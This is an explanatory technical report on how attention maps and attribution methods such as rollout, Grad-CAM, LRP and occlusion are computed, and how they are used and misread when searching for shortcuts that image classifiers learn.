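# Using attention maps to find shortcuts learned by image classifiers

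## What shortcuts and attention maps are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Training adjusts the program until its answers match the labels on a set of example images. Sometimes the trained classifier relies on a shortcut, a pattern that merely accompanies a label in those examples, such as a background. Attention maps are heatmaps that show which regions of an image a model weights or responds to, and they are widely used to find shortcuts.

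Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice its flaw. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 named snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with the regions behind each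 prediction marked, three trusted it and 25 named the snow.

The sample is small. Every student also answered twice, so a second look at the pictures may explain some of the change, though probably not a jump from 12 to 25. The case is also easy, since snow is visible, has a name and is in a part of the picture anyone can point to.

### What counts as a shortcut

The snow is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the classifier is meant to use. Many papers call this a "spurious feature". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a formal definition, which starts with the subset of input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions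 on such a correlation.

Under this definition, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, however strongly the feature correlates with the label. Snow predicted "wolf" perfectly in the 20 training pictures but was still the wrong evidence. Shortcuts therefore can't be identified from the image alone. If someone wanted to sort bird photographs by habitat, the lake would be the right evidence and the bird's webbed feet would be the shortcut.

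Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so that correlation exists in the world. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from who took them. Hospital tags in chest X-rays are a medical example of the second kind. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

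### Why training rewards shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error, which is the difference between the model's output and the label. The model receives only images and labels, with no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird, so it can learn to rely on any feature that reduces the error.

An invented example shows how much a shortcut can reduce training error. Suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A model that uses only the background can classify 950 of them correctly. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A model that always gives each label a probability of 50% has an error of 0.69 per picture. A model that gives 95%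 probability to the bird that matches the background has an error of 0.05 on each typical picture and 3.0 on each of the 50 exceptions, for an average of about 0.20. This is about 70% lower than the error of the first model, and the second model can achieve it without learning anything about birds.

According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), once the model fits the typical examples confidently, their error tends to flatten out, leaving little gradient (the signal that directs changes to the weights) to push the model towards the intended features. The model then tends to overfit to the exceptions. If there are 50 exceptional pictures, it can memorise them.

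The reason classifiers rely on the background rather than the intended feature is less settled. Steinmann and colleagues point to a bias towards simple solutions, and to cases where the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut. They also cite work in which models relied on shortcuts that were not inherently easier to learn.

The usual test does not reveal the shortcut, because the test images are drawn at random from the same dataset as the training images. In the hypothetical example, 95% of waterbirds in the test images are also on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 95%. The same classifier would score 5% on images where 95% of waterbirds are on land and 95% of landbirds are on water.

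Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the same thing with drawings of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could separate them by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. A small network learned to use location. It did well on new images of the same kind but fell to chance accuracy once the objects could appear anywhere. Testing on images from the original source could not have shown which of the three rules it had learned, because all three work on those images. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut accordingly, as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data.

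Test scores on data from the same source as the training data can rank two models in the wrong order. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-back posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. After they removed many of the words that do not generalise, the retrained version scored lower on the posts, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%.

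The standard test bed for images is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), much like the invented example. They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest, with 95% of each type of bird on the matching background in the training set. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on the mismatched combinations, so this one had also learned something about the birds, which shows that a network can rely on a shortcut only partly. It had also fitted essentially every training image, including the mismatched ones, so its training error did not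 reveal the shortcut.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the Waterbirds dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds, which distorts worst-group scores.

The 2019 accuracies are out of date, but models still rely on shortcuts. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that background errors persist in large versions of CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text, and concluded that scale alone does not remove them. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found that ordinary vision models attend to the background in Waterbirds, and to hair colour in a set of celebrity faces with a deliberately introduced correlation.

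### Networks and heatmaps

Most image classifiers are one of two kinds of network. The first, a convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, so it processes neighbouring pixels together by design. Each layer produces a stack of grids, called feature maps, that record where in the image a given pattern occurs. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. In each layer, the patches exchange information through attention, with every patch taking in a weighted mixture of the contents of all the others, near or far. The network has to learn almost all the spatial relations between patches from data. It also processes one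 extra item, the CLS token (short for "classification"), which corresponds to no part of the image. This token gathers information from the patches, and the final step of the network takes its last state as input.

Either kind of network ends in class scores, one number for each possible label, and the highest score decides the prediction.

A model's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. The network that learned the location of the stars and moons had no convolutional filters, and Geirhos and colleagues write that a convolutional network could not have learned that shortcut. Among the CLIP models in *Concept Regions Matter*, those with smaller patches relied less on the background.

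In this report, "attention map" means any heatmap that assigns a number to each pixel or region of an image and shows the numbers as colours over it. The numbers can mean different things. Raw attention consists of the weights that a transformer layer assigns to the patches, before any further processing. An attribution method divides the credit for a particular output, such as the score for "wolf", among the regions. The attribution for "wolf" can therefore differ from the one for "husky", but raw attention from the CLS token is the same for both.

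### Two tasks with faint evidence

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes that look almost alike, such as bird species or car models. *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, where the useful differences are in details such as the ears, nose or tail. Differences between classes are small, while pose, scale and rotation vary a great deal within each class. The most popular benchmark, CUB-200-2011 (the source of the birds in Waterbirds), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species. With so few, a type of perch or a stretch of sky can correlate with one species by chance. A classifier may then learn to predict the label from anything else in the picture that correlates with it, instead of from a detail of the beak.

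Forgery detection is the task of determining whether an image is genuine or has been tampered with or made by an image generator. Tampering and generation leave traces, such as blending edges around a swapped face, distorted textures, and regular patterns from upsampling (the step that enlarges a coarse image into a fine one). *Detection of Deepfake Videos Using Long Distance Attention* (2021) treats the task as closely related to fine-grained classification, since both separate things that look very similar.

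The imbalance may be worse here, because what a picture shows often has no bearing on whether it is genuine. *Structured Local Differential Modeling for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that recognisable content is a strong signal that dominates training and suppresses the weak low-level traces. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) proposes that whenever the traces are subtle, detectors built on large pretrained models rely on what those models already encode, such as a face's identity or the type of object. In its analysis, images of the same person or object type still clustered together inside the network after training for forgery detection. This fits the hypothesis, but a network can encode a face's identity without its output depending on it.

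### Comparing the map with the evidence

Shortcut learning is nicknamed "Clever Hans" after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not.

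Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. In their best-known example, they compared two classifiers that both did well on a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. For a deep neural network, the heatmap for "horse" was bright on the horse and its rider. For an older type of classifier, it was brightest in the lower left corner, on a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tag was available to both models as a shortcut, but only the older one relied on it. Cutting out the tag weakened the older classifier's decision considerably and left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

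The basic debugging method is to compute a heatmap for a prediction and compare it with the region where the evidence lies. Brightness outside that region is grounds for suspecting a shortcut. This requires someone to know where the evidence lies, which is easy for a horse but harder for bird species. *Detection of Deepfake Videos Using Long Distance Attention* points out that the parts human annotators mark are not always the ones that best separate the classes.

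The comparison also assumes that the map reflects what the model uses, a property called faithfulness. An unfaithful map may highlight the background when the model doesn't use it, or highlight the animal when the model relies on a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked for faithfulness by changing the tag and observing the model's output. Many papers show heatmaps without such a check.

The other open assumption is that the shortcut has a specific location in the image, as snow and source tags do. But *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) studied pictures in which a generator had filled in only one region, and found that general-purpose detectors failed to locate that region. The detectors instead responded to traces that the generator's image-encoding stage leaves across the entire picture, including the parts that show the original scene.

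## How the maps are computed

Some methods for making heatmaps use the attention weights that a vision transformer computes while classifying the image. Others work out how much the score for one label depends on each region of the image, by using gradients, by passing credit backwards through the network, or by covering parts of the image and running the classifier again.

### Raw attention

A vision transformer works on tokens, one for each patch plus the CLS token. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers from each token's current contents, called its query, key and value. It compares each token's query with every token's key and turns the results into weights:

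$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of each query or key. The softmax function makes all the weights positive and each row of $A$ add up to one. The row for the CLS token therefore lists the proportions in which the layer mixes the tokens' values for that token. Each layer does this several times in parallel, using "heads" that each have their own learned weights.

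A raw attention map usually shows the CLS token's row of the last layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads. The CLS token's weight on itself is removed, and each remaining weight is placed at its patch's position in the image grid.

A bright patch is one whose value has a large weight in what the CLS token takes in at that layer. Such a patch can still have little effect on the prediction if its value hardly changes any class score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that the weights leave out everything the other parts of the network do. By the last layer, a patch's token also includes content from other patches, taken in at every earlier layer.

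The map is also the same for every label, because the network computes the class scores only after the attention. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, point out that attention maps are not specific to the task the model is doing. This matters most when developers keep a pretrained transformer fixed and train only a final classification step. Raw attention is then identical before and after training, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that the final step has learned.

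### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to trace a token's contents back to the input. They developed it for text, but it works the same way on image patches.

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a token keeps much of what it already held. Rollout accounts for this by averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token takes only from itself. It then multiplies the layers together:

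$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

Layer 1 is nearest the image, and the CLS row of $R$ is the map. An invented example with one CLS token, two patches and two layers shows the effect. Each row lists the weights on the CLS token, patch 1 and patch 2, in that order.

| Row | Raw attention | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
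| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

The averaged CLS row of layer 2 says how to combine the three averaged rows of layer 1:

$$0.6\,(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.1\,(0.05, 0.9, 0.05) + 0.3\,(0.05, 0.25, 0.7) = (0.38, 0.345, 0.275)$$

Raw attention in the last layer is three times as high for patch 2 as for patch 1, but rollout gives patch 1 the higher value. Two standard maps of the same model can therefore show different regions as brighter, even when both are computed correctly.

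Splitting the result into paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) does, shows why. Of patch 1's 0.345, 0.18 comes through the CLS token, which already contained a lot of information from patch 1 after the first layer. Another 0.09 comes through patch 1's own token. The last 0.075 comes through patch 2's token, which already contained some information from patch 1 when the CLS token attended to it. That last part is included in patch 2's score under raw attention.

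The equal split between attention and identity is an assumption, and a real network's layers may keep more or less than half of their input. In the example, leaving out the identity matrix gives patch 1 a lead of 0.58 to 0.30, while giving it 90% of the weight leaves the patches almost level, at 0.078 and 0.075.

Rollout also assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer. Chefer and colleagues objected in 2020 that rollout often highlights irrelevant patches and cannot distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) repeats the second objection. Like raw attention, rollout gives the same map for an image whichever label is being explained.

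### Weighting attention by its effect on a label

Gradients make attention maps class-specific. A gradient here is the rate at which a class score changes with some quantity in the network, such as one attention weight.

Gradient-weighted rollout goes back to code that Jacob Gildenblat published in 2020. As *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes it, the method multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score, averages over the heads and then multiplies the layers together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, build their relevance maps from the same ingredients:

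$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn. Because $R + \bar{A}R$ equals $(I + \bar{A})R$, this is still a rollout, but it counts only attention that raises the chosen score. The gradients also give more weight to the heads that matter for that score, whereas a plain average weights all heads equally.

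Suppose that in layer 2 of the example, the gradient of the "wolf" score is +1 for attention to patch 1 and −1 for attention to patch 2, and the signs are reversed for "husky". The weighted values for patches 1 and 2 are then 0.2 and 0 for "wolf", and 0 and 0.6 for "husky", so the strong attention to patch 2 supports "husky".

The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues has nearly the same form, but replaces $A$ with scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, explained below. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) uses only the gradient with respect to the attention weights and combines it over all layers.

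### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, whose late layers still have a spatial layout. Grad-CAM gives every feature map $F^k$ in such a layer a weight for the chosen class $c$ and adds the maps up:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F^k\right)$$

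Here $y^c$ is the class score before the final softmax, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average gradient over the grid. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only what raises the score.

In an invented example, a layer has a grid of four cells and two feature maps, one that responds to pointed ears and one that responds to snow. For "wolf", the gradients average −0.5 over the four cells of the ear map and +1 over those of the snow map. For "husky", the averages are +1 and −0.5.

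| Cell | Ears | Snow | Sum for "wolf" | Map for "wolf" | Map for "husky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Top right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The "wolf" map is brightest on the snow and the "husky" map on the ears. However, averaging the gradients hides differences between locations. If the four snow gradients were 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, snow in the bottom right would matter four times as much as snow at the top, but Grad-CAM would use a weight of 1 everywhere.

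Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer requires choosing what to use as the feature map. The classifier reads only the final state of the CLS token, so the gradients for the patches' final states are all zero. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues therefore used the CLS row of the last attention layer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the patch tokens at the start of the last block. Both groups call the result Grad-CAM, although they compute it from different parts of the model.

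### Input gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient all the way back to the pixels $x$:

$$M^c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x}\right|$$

In a gradient map, bright pixels are those where a tiny change would change the score. These may not be the pixels the prediction depends on. If a snowy field has already raised the "wolf" score as high as it will go, a small change to the snow barely affects the score, so the gradient there is near zero, even if removing all the snow would change the prediction.

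Pixel gradients also tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces this by adding random noise to the image, computing a gradient map for each of $N$ noisy copies and averaging them:

$$M^c_{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M^c(x + \varepsilon_n), \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The usual noise level $\sigma$ is 10–20% of the difference between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The average is easier to read, but it still measures sensitivity to small changes.

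### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a total to divide up. It starts at the output and moves back one layer at a time, sharing out each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In one common version, which counts only positive contributions, a unit $j$ with activation $x_j$ receives:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{(x_j w_{ji})^+}{\sum_{j'}(x_{j'} w_{j'i})^+}\,R_i$$

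The weight $w_{ji}$ connects unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the layer above. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit with relevance 1, they receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the relevance at the start. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps from this method to find the source tag on the horse pictures.

Sharing out the relevance is harder in transformers because an attention layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, while an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. Chefer and colleagues proved in 2020 that the basic rule does not preserve the total relevance in this case, and added a step that rescales it. AttnLRP, a later version for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the two quantities.

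LRP's rules are still changing. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that earlier versions left out the relevance of position encodings, the numbers that record where each patch sits in the image. Maps made from that relevance alone looked about as good as AttnLRP's. *HiLRP* (2026) extended attention-aware LRP to five transformers whose patch grid shrinks through the layers. Without extra rules for the shrinking steps, relevance fell to exactly zero in the deeper layers of four of them and grew more than threefold in the fifth.

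### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. It slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each position:

$$M^c(r) = y^c(x) - y^c(x \text{ with region } r \text{ covered})$$

An occlusion map is made by covering one square of the image at a time and measuring how much the classifier's score, or its output probability, changes. Unlike a gradient, this measures the effect of a large change to the image. But if there is snow on both sides of a wolf, covering one side may leave the score unchanged because the snow on the other side is enough, and the map will then be dark on both sides. The map also depends on the size of the square, and the classifier may never have seen such a square in training.

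Two methods related to occlusion cover many regions at once. RISE applies thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each by the classifier's score for the masked image. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the husky pictures in their experiment, hides different combinations of irregular regions and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

Running the classifier many times is slow. On the hardware that Nishankar and colleagues used, occlusion took 11 seconds per image, RISE 0.67 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.03 seconds.

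### Which maps depend on the label

Someone looking for a shortcut needs to know whether the snow raised the score for "wolf". A map that is the same for every label cannot show this, because a bright region might raise the score for "wolf", raise the score for "husky" or lower both.

| Map | What a bright region means | Does it depend on the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | The CLS token takes a large share from this patch in one layer | No |
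| Attention rollout | The CLS token takes a large share from this patch over all layers, if attention combines linearly | No |
| Gradient-weighted rollout and relevance maps | Attention traced back to this patch raises the score | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Patterns that raise the score occur here | Yes |
| Input gradients and SmoothGrad | Small changes here move the score | In principle, but often little in practice |
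| LRP | A large part of the score traces back to here | In principle, but often little in practice |
| Occlusion | Covering this region lowers the score | Yes |

The "in principle" entries are based on tests with pictures of two objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that methods which trace a score back to the pixels gave nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same photograph. Chefer and colleagues reported the same in 2020 for LRP on a vision transformer. Of the older methods they tried, only Grad-CAM gave different maps for the two objects, and they did not find those maps convincing. Chefer and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but anyone can repeat the test by computing maps for two labels and comparing them.

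### What distorts a map before anyone reads it

Most maps are much coarser than the images they cover. A vision transformer with 196 patches gives a 14 by 14 attention map. Many other networks end in a 7 by 7 grid, so for an image 224 pixels wide, software enlarges each cell 32 times in each direction. Enlarging blends neighbouring cells into smooth blobs that look precise but add no detail. One cell can contain both a bird's beak and the branch behind it, and the upsampling patterns in a generated image are much finer than the beak. Nishankar and colleagues traced the square blocks in many Grad-CAM pictures to this enlargement.

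Software usually normalises each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which removes the original scale. In the Grad-CAM example, the "wolf" column's values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4 become 0, 0.125, 0.25 and 1. Values a hundred times smaller would give the same picture, so a map in which no region matters much can look as vivid as one with a decisive region, and brightness can't be compared between images. Some pipelines also take absolute values before normalising, as Nishankar and colleagues did, which gives evidence for a label and evidence against it the same colour.

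Applying a cutoff to the map adds another choice. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects, which would keep both bottom cells of the example. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut off maps of forgery detectors at 0.5, which would keep only the bottom right cell. They used Grad-CAM for convolutional networks and relevance maps for vision transformers, so some of the differences between their detectors could come from the maps.

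The map also depends on the layer used to compute it. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM separates classes less well in earlier layers. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on one vision transformer with different software and a smaller sample, their measure of how much the map changes under slight noise fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They attributed the drop to the software and the choice of layer.

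The map also depends on the target label, which many tools set to the predicted label by default. In the example where a classifier mislabels a husky on snow as a wolf, the map for "wolf" highlights the snow. The map for the correct label, "husky", would highlight the ears, so someone who looked only at that map would miss the shortcut.

#### Outlier tokens

Large vision transformers can also produce bright spots that have little to do with the patches under them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) recounts a finding by Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, that some patch tokens develop unusually high norms, meaning their values are very large overall. These outlier tokens appear in uninformative areas and attract a lot of attention from other tokens.

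*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises the evidence, most of which comes from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. Outlier tokens tend to occur where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. They are less useful than ordinary tokens for reconstructing their own patch's pixels, but more useful for classifying the whole image. The network therefore seems to reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

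These outliers can mislead a search for shortcuts because they are likely to appear in plain areas such as sky or snow. A bright spot in the sky above a bird looks like a background shortcut, but the token there may contain information about the bird. A map could also miss a real shortcut if information about a hospital tag is stored in a token far from the tag. Normalisation makes the problem worse by darkening the other patches. If one patch of sky has an attention weight of 0.30 and the patches on the bird have 0.03 each, the bird will be almost black.

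Darcet and colleagues addressed this by training the network with a few extra empty tokens, called registers, that give it somewhere else to store this information. The map then leaves out the registers. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* instead takes an already trained network and edits the activations of the neurons that create the outliers.

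How many models have the problem depends partly on how outliers are defined. Darcet and colleagues used a norm above 150 for DINOv2, a cutoff that may not suit other models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), which compares several architectures, counts the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. This definition can be applied to any model, but it finds outliers even when the top 2% barely differ from the rest. Plotting the norms next to the attention map shows whether a bright spot falls on a token with a much higher norm than the others.

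### How far the methods agree

Abnar and Zuidema tested a small text model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared attention with the effect of blanking out each word, the textual version of occlusion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The correlation with input gradients was 0.46 for raw attention and 0.54 for rollout. On a second model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, neither method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.13. Rollout correlated more strongly than raw attention in every comparison, but the level of agreement depended heavily on the model.

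For images, the broadest recent comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, which ran 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. It recorded how often the brightest point of each map fell inside a box around the labelled object. On a standard vision transformer, the results were:

| Map | Brightest point inside the box |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 93% |
| AttnLRP | 83% |
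| Occlusion | 76% |
| Input gradients | 65% |
| Attention rollout | 64% |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 49% |
| A point chosen at random | about 60% |

The gap between Grad-CAM and rollout means that in at least 29% of the photographs, one map peaked inside the box and the other outside it. *HiLRP*, whose figures overlap with these, reports a wider gap on a second plain transformer, 90% against 48%.

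A high score in this table does not show that a map is correct, because if a classifier relies on the background, its map should peak outside the box. The boxes are also large and central, which raises the score of any map with a single blob in the middle. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of a map's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline. On the same transformer, the share was 56% for Grad-CAM, 30% for input gradients and 18% for a random map.

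The ranking of the methods also varied between networks, with an average correlation of only 0.35 between the rankings on two networks. Grad-CAM came first on several networks, but on a transformer with "linear" attention, which takes less computation, its brightest point fell inside the box 55% of the time, worse than chance. *HiLRP* attributes this to the lack of a final spatial grid in that design. Nishankar and colleagues checked and found that the network does have one. They argue instead that each cell of the grid already mixes information from the whole image. Rollout cannot run on six of the seven transformers in the benchmark, including this one, because they have no CLS token.

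Smaller comparisons have produced conflicting results. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, found Grad-CAM precise and gradient-weighted rollout more scattered. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found that plain rollout did better than Grad-CAM on a small transformer that classifies defects in semiconductor wafers. It deleted image regions, starting with the brightest on the map, and measured how well the prediction held up, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.221 and Grad-CAM 0.492, slightly worse than the 0.480 for deleting regions in random order. On a second dataset of industrial defects, RISE did better than rollout.

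The poor Grad-CAM result may be partly due to its set-up. The test applied the method to the last transformer layer. If it used that layer's output, the patches' gradients would have been zero and the map close to meaningless. Papers often show Grad-CAM maps of vision transformers without naming the layer, so readers can't rule out this problem.

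## From single heatmaps to patterns across a dataset

Developers often look for shortcuts by viewing a handful of heatmaps. These can suggest a shortcut, but the classifier may treat the thousands of other pictures in the dataset differently. To check whether the pattern holds, researchers turn the maps into numbers and then group or average them over many pictures.

### Why a few heatmaps prove little

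Readers rarely know why a paper shows the heatmaps it does. *A matter of attitude* (2023), which compares ways of drawing gradient maps, notes that papers commonly show only a few examples, and that none of the earlier papers it follows explains how they were chosen. Someone with 10,000 maps can find five that support almost any conclusion, perhaps just by preferring the ones that look clear. *A matter of attitude* instead drew its examples at random from the correctly classified pictures. Random selection is fairer, but using only correctly classified pictures leaves out mistakes such as the husky on snow, where a shortcut does visible harm. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, calls the choice of representative examples an under-explored topic.

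Many shortcuts also affect only a minority of pictures. The source tag in the horse case was on about a fifth of the horse pictures. A random draw of five horse pictures has a 33% chance of including none with the tag, and a draw of ten still has an 11% chance. If a shortcut is in 5% of pictures, a reviewer needs to look at 59 random maps to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and a single odd map is easy to dismiss as noise.

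A single heatmap also gives the viewer nothing to compare it with. If a third of the brightness is on the background, whether that is a lot depends on how much of the picture is background and what the same method shows for a model without the shortcut. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) warned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging maps by eye alone can be misleading.

### Measuring overlap with the evidence

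An evidence mask is an outline, drawn by a person or a program, of the region that should justify the label. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes three ways to compare a map with such a region.

The first is the share of the map's total weight that falls inside the mask. If $M_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, and no value is negative, the share is:

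$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{mask}} M_p}{\sum_{p} M_p}$$

Suppose the mask covers 10% of the image. A uniform map has 10% of its weight inside the mask, so a map with 15% inside is only 1.5 times as concentrated there as one that contains no information. This is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the right region. If the mask covered 1% of the image, the same 15% would be 15 times the baseline. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this ratio, the share of weight divided by the share of area, to track which objects on the screen mattered to networks that play video games.

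The ratio can't vary much when the object is large. If the mask covers 80% of the image, a uniform map puts 80% of its weight inside the mask, and a perfect map has a ratio of only 1.25. *Score-CAM* (2019), which proposed the share-of-weight measure, notes that images mostly filled by the object are unsuitable for this test, and that there are many of them in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

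Intersection over union instead compares the mask with the region of the map above a chosen cutoff. It divides the area the two share by the area that either of them covers. For example, the mask might cover 10 cells of a 100-cell image. If the cutoff keeps 10 cells and four are in the mask, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. If a lower cutoff keeps 30 cells and eight are in the mask, the score is 8/32, which is also 0.25. The two highlighted regions look quite different, so a score is hard to interpret without its cutoff.

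The score on the peak-in-region test, or "pointing game", is the percentage of images where the brightest point of the map is inside the region. The test needs no cutoff, but it doesn't account for the rest of the map. A map that peaks on a bird's beak would pass even if most of its weight were on the branch.

A uniform map is also too easy a baseline, because a map can score well just by being bright in the middle of the picture or along sharp outlines. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested maps of a forgery detector on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region. A random map had 16.8% of its weight inside that region. Occlusion did best, with 28.7%, but a map that just traced the edges in the photograph, without using the detector, had 25.2%. In the peak test, the edge map scored 65.0%, ahead of occlusion at 60.5%.

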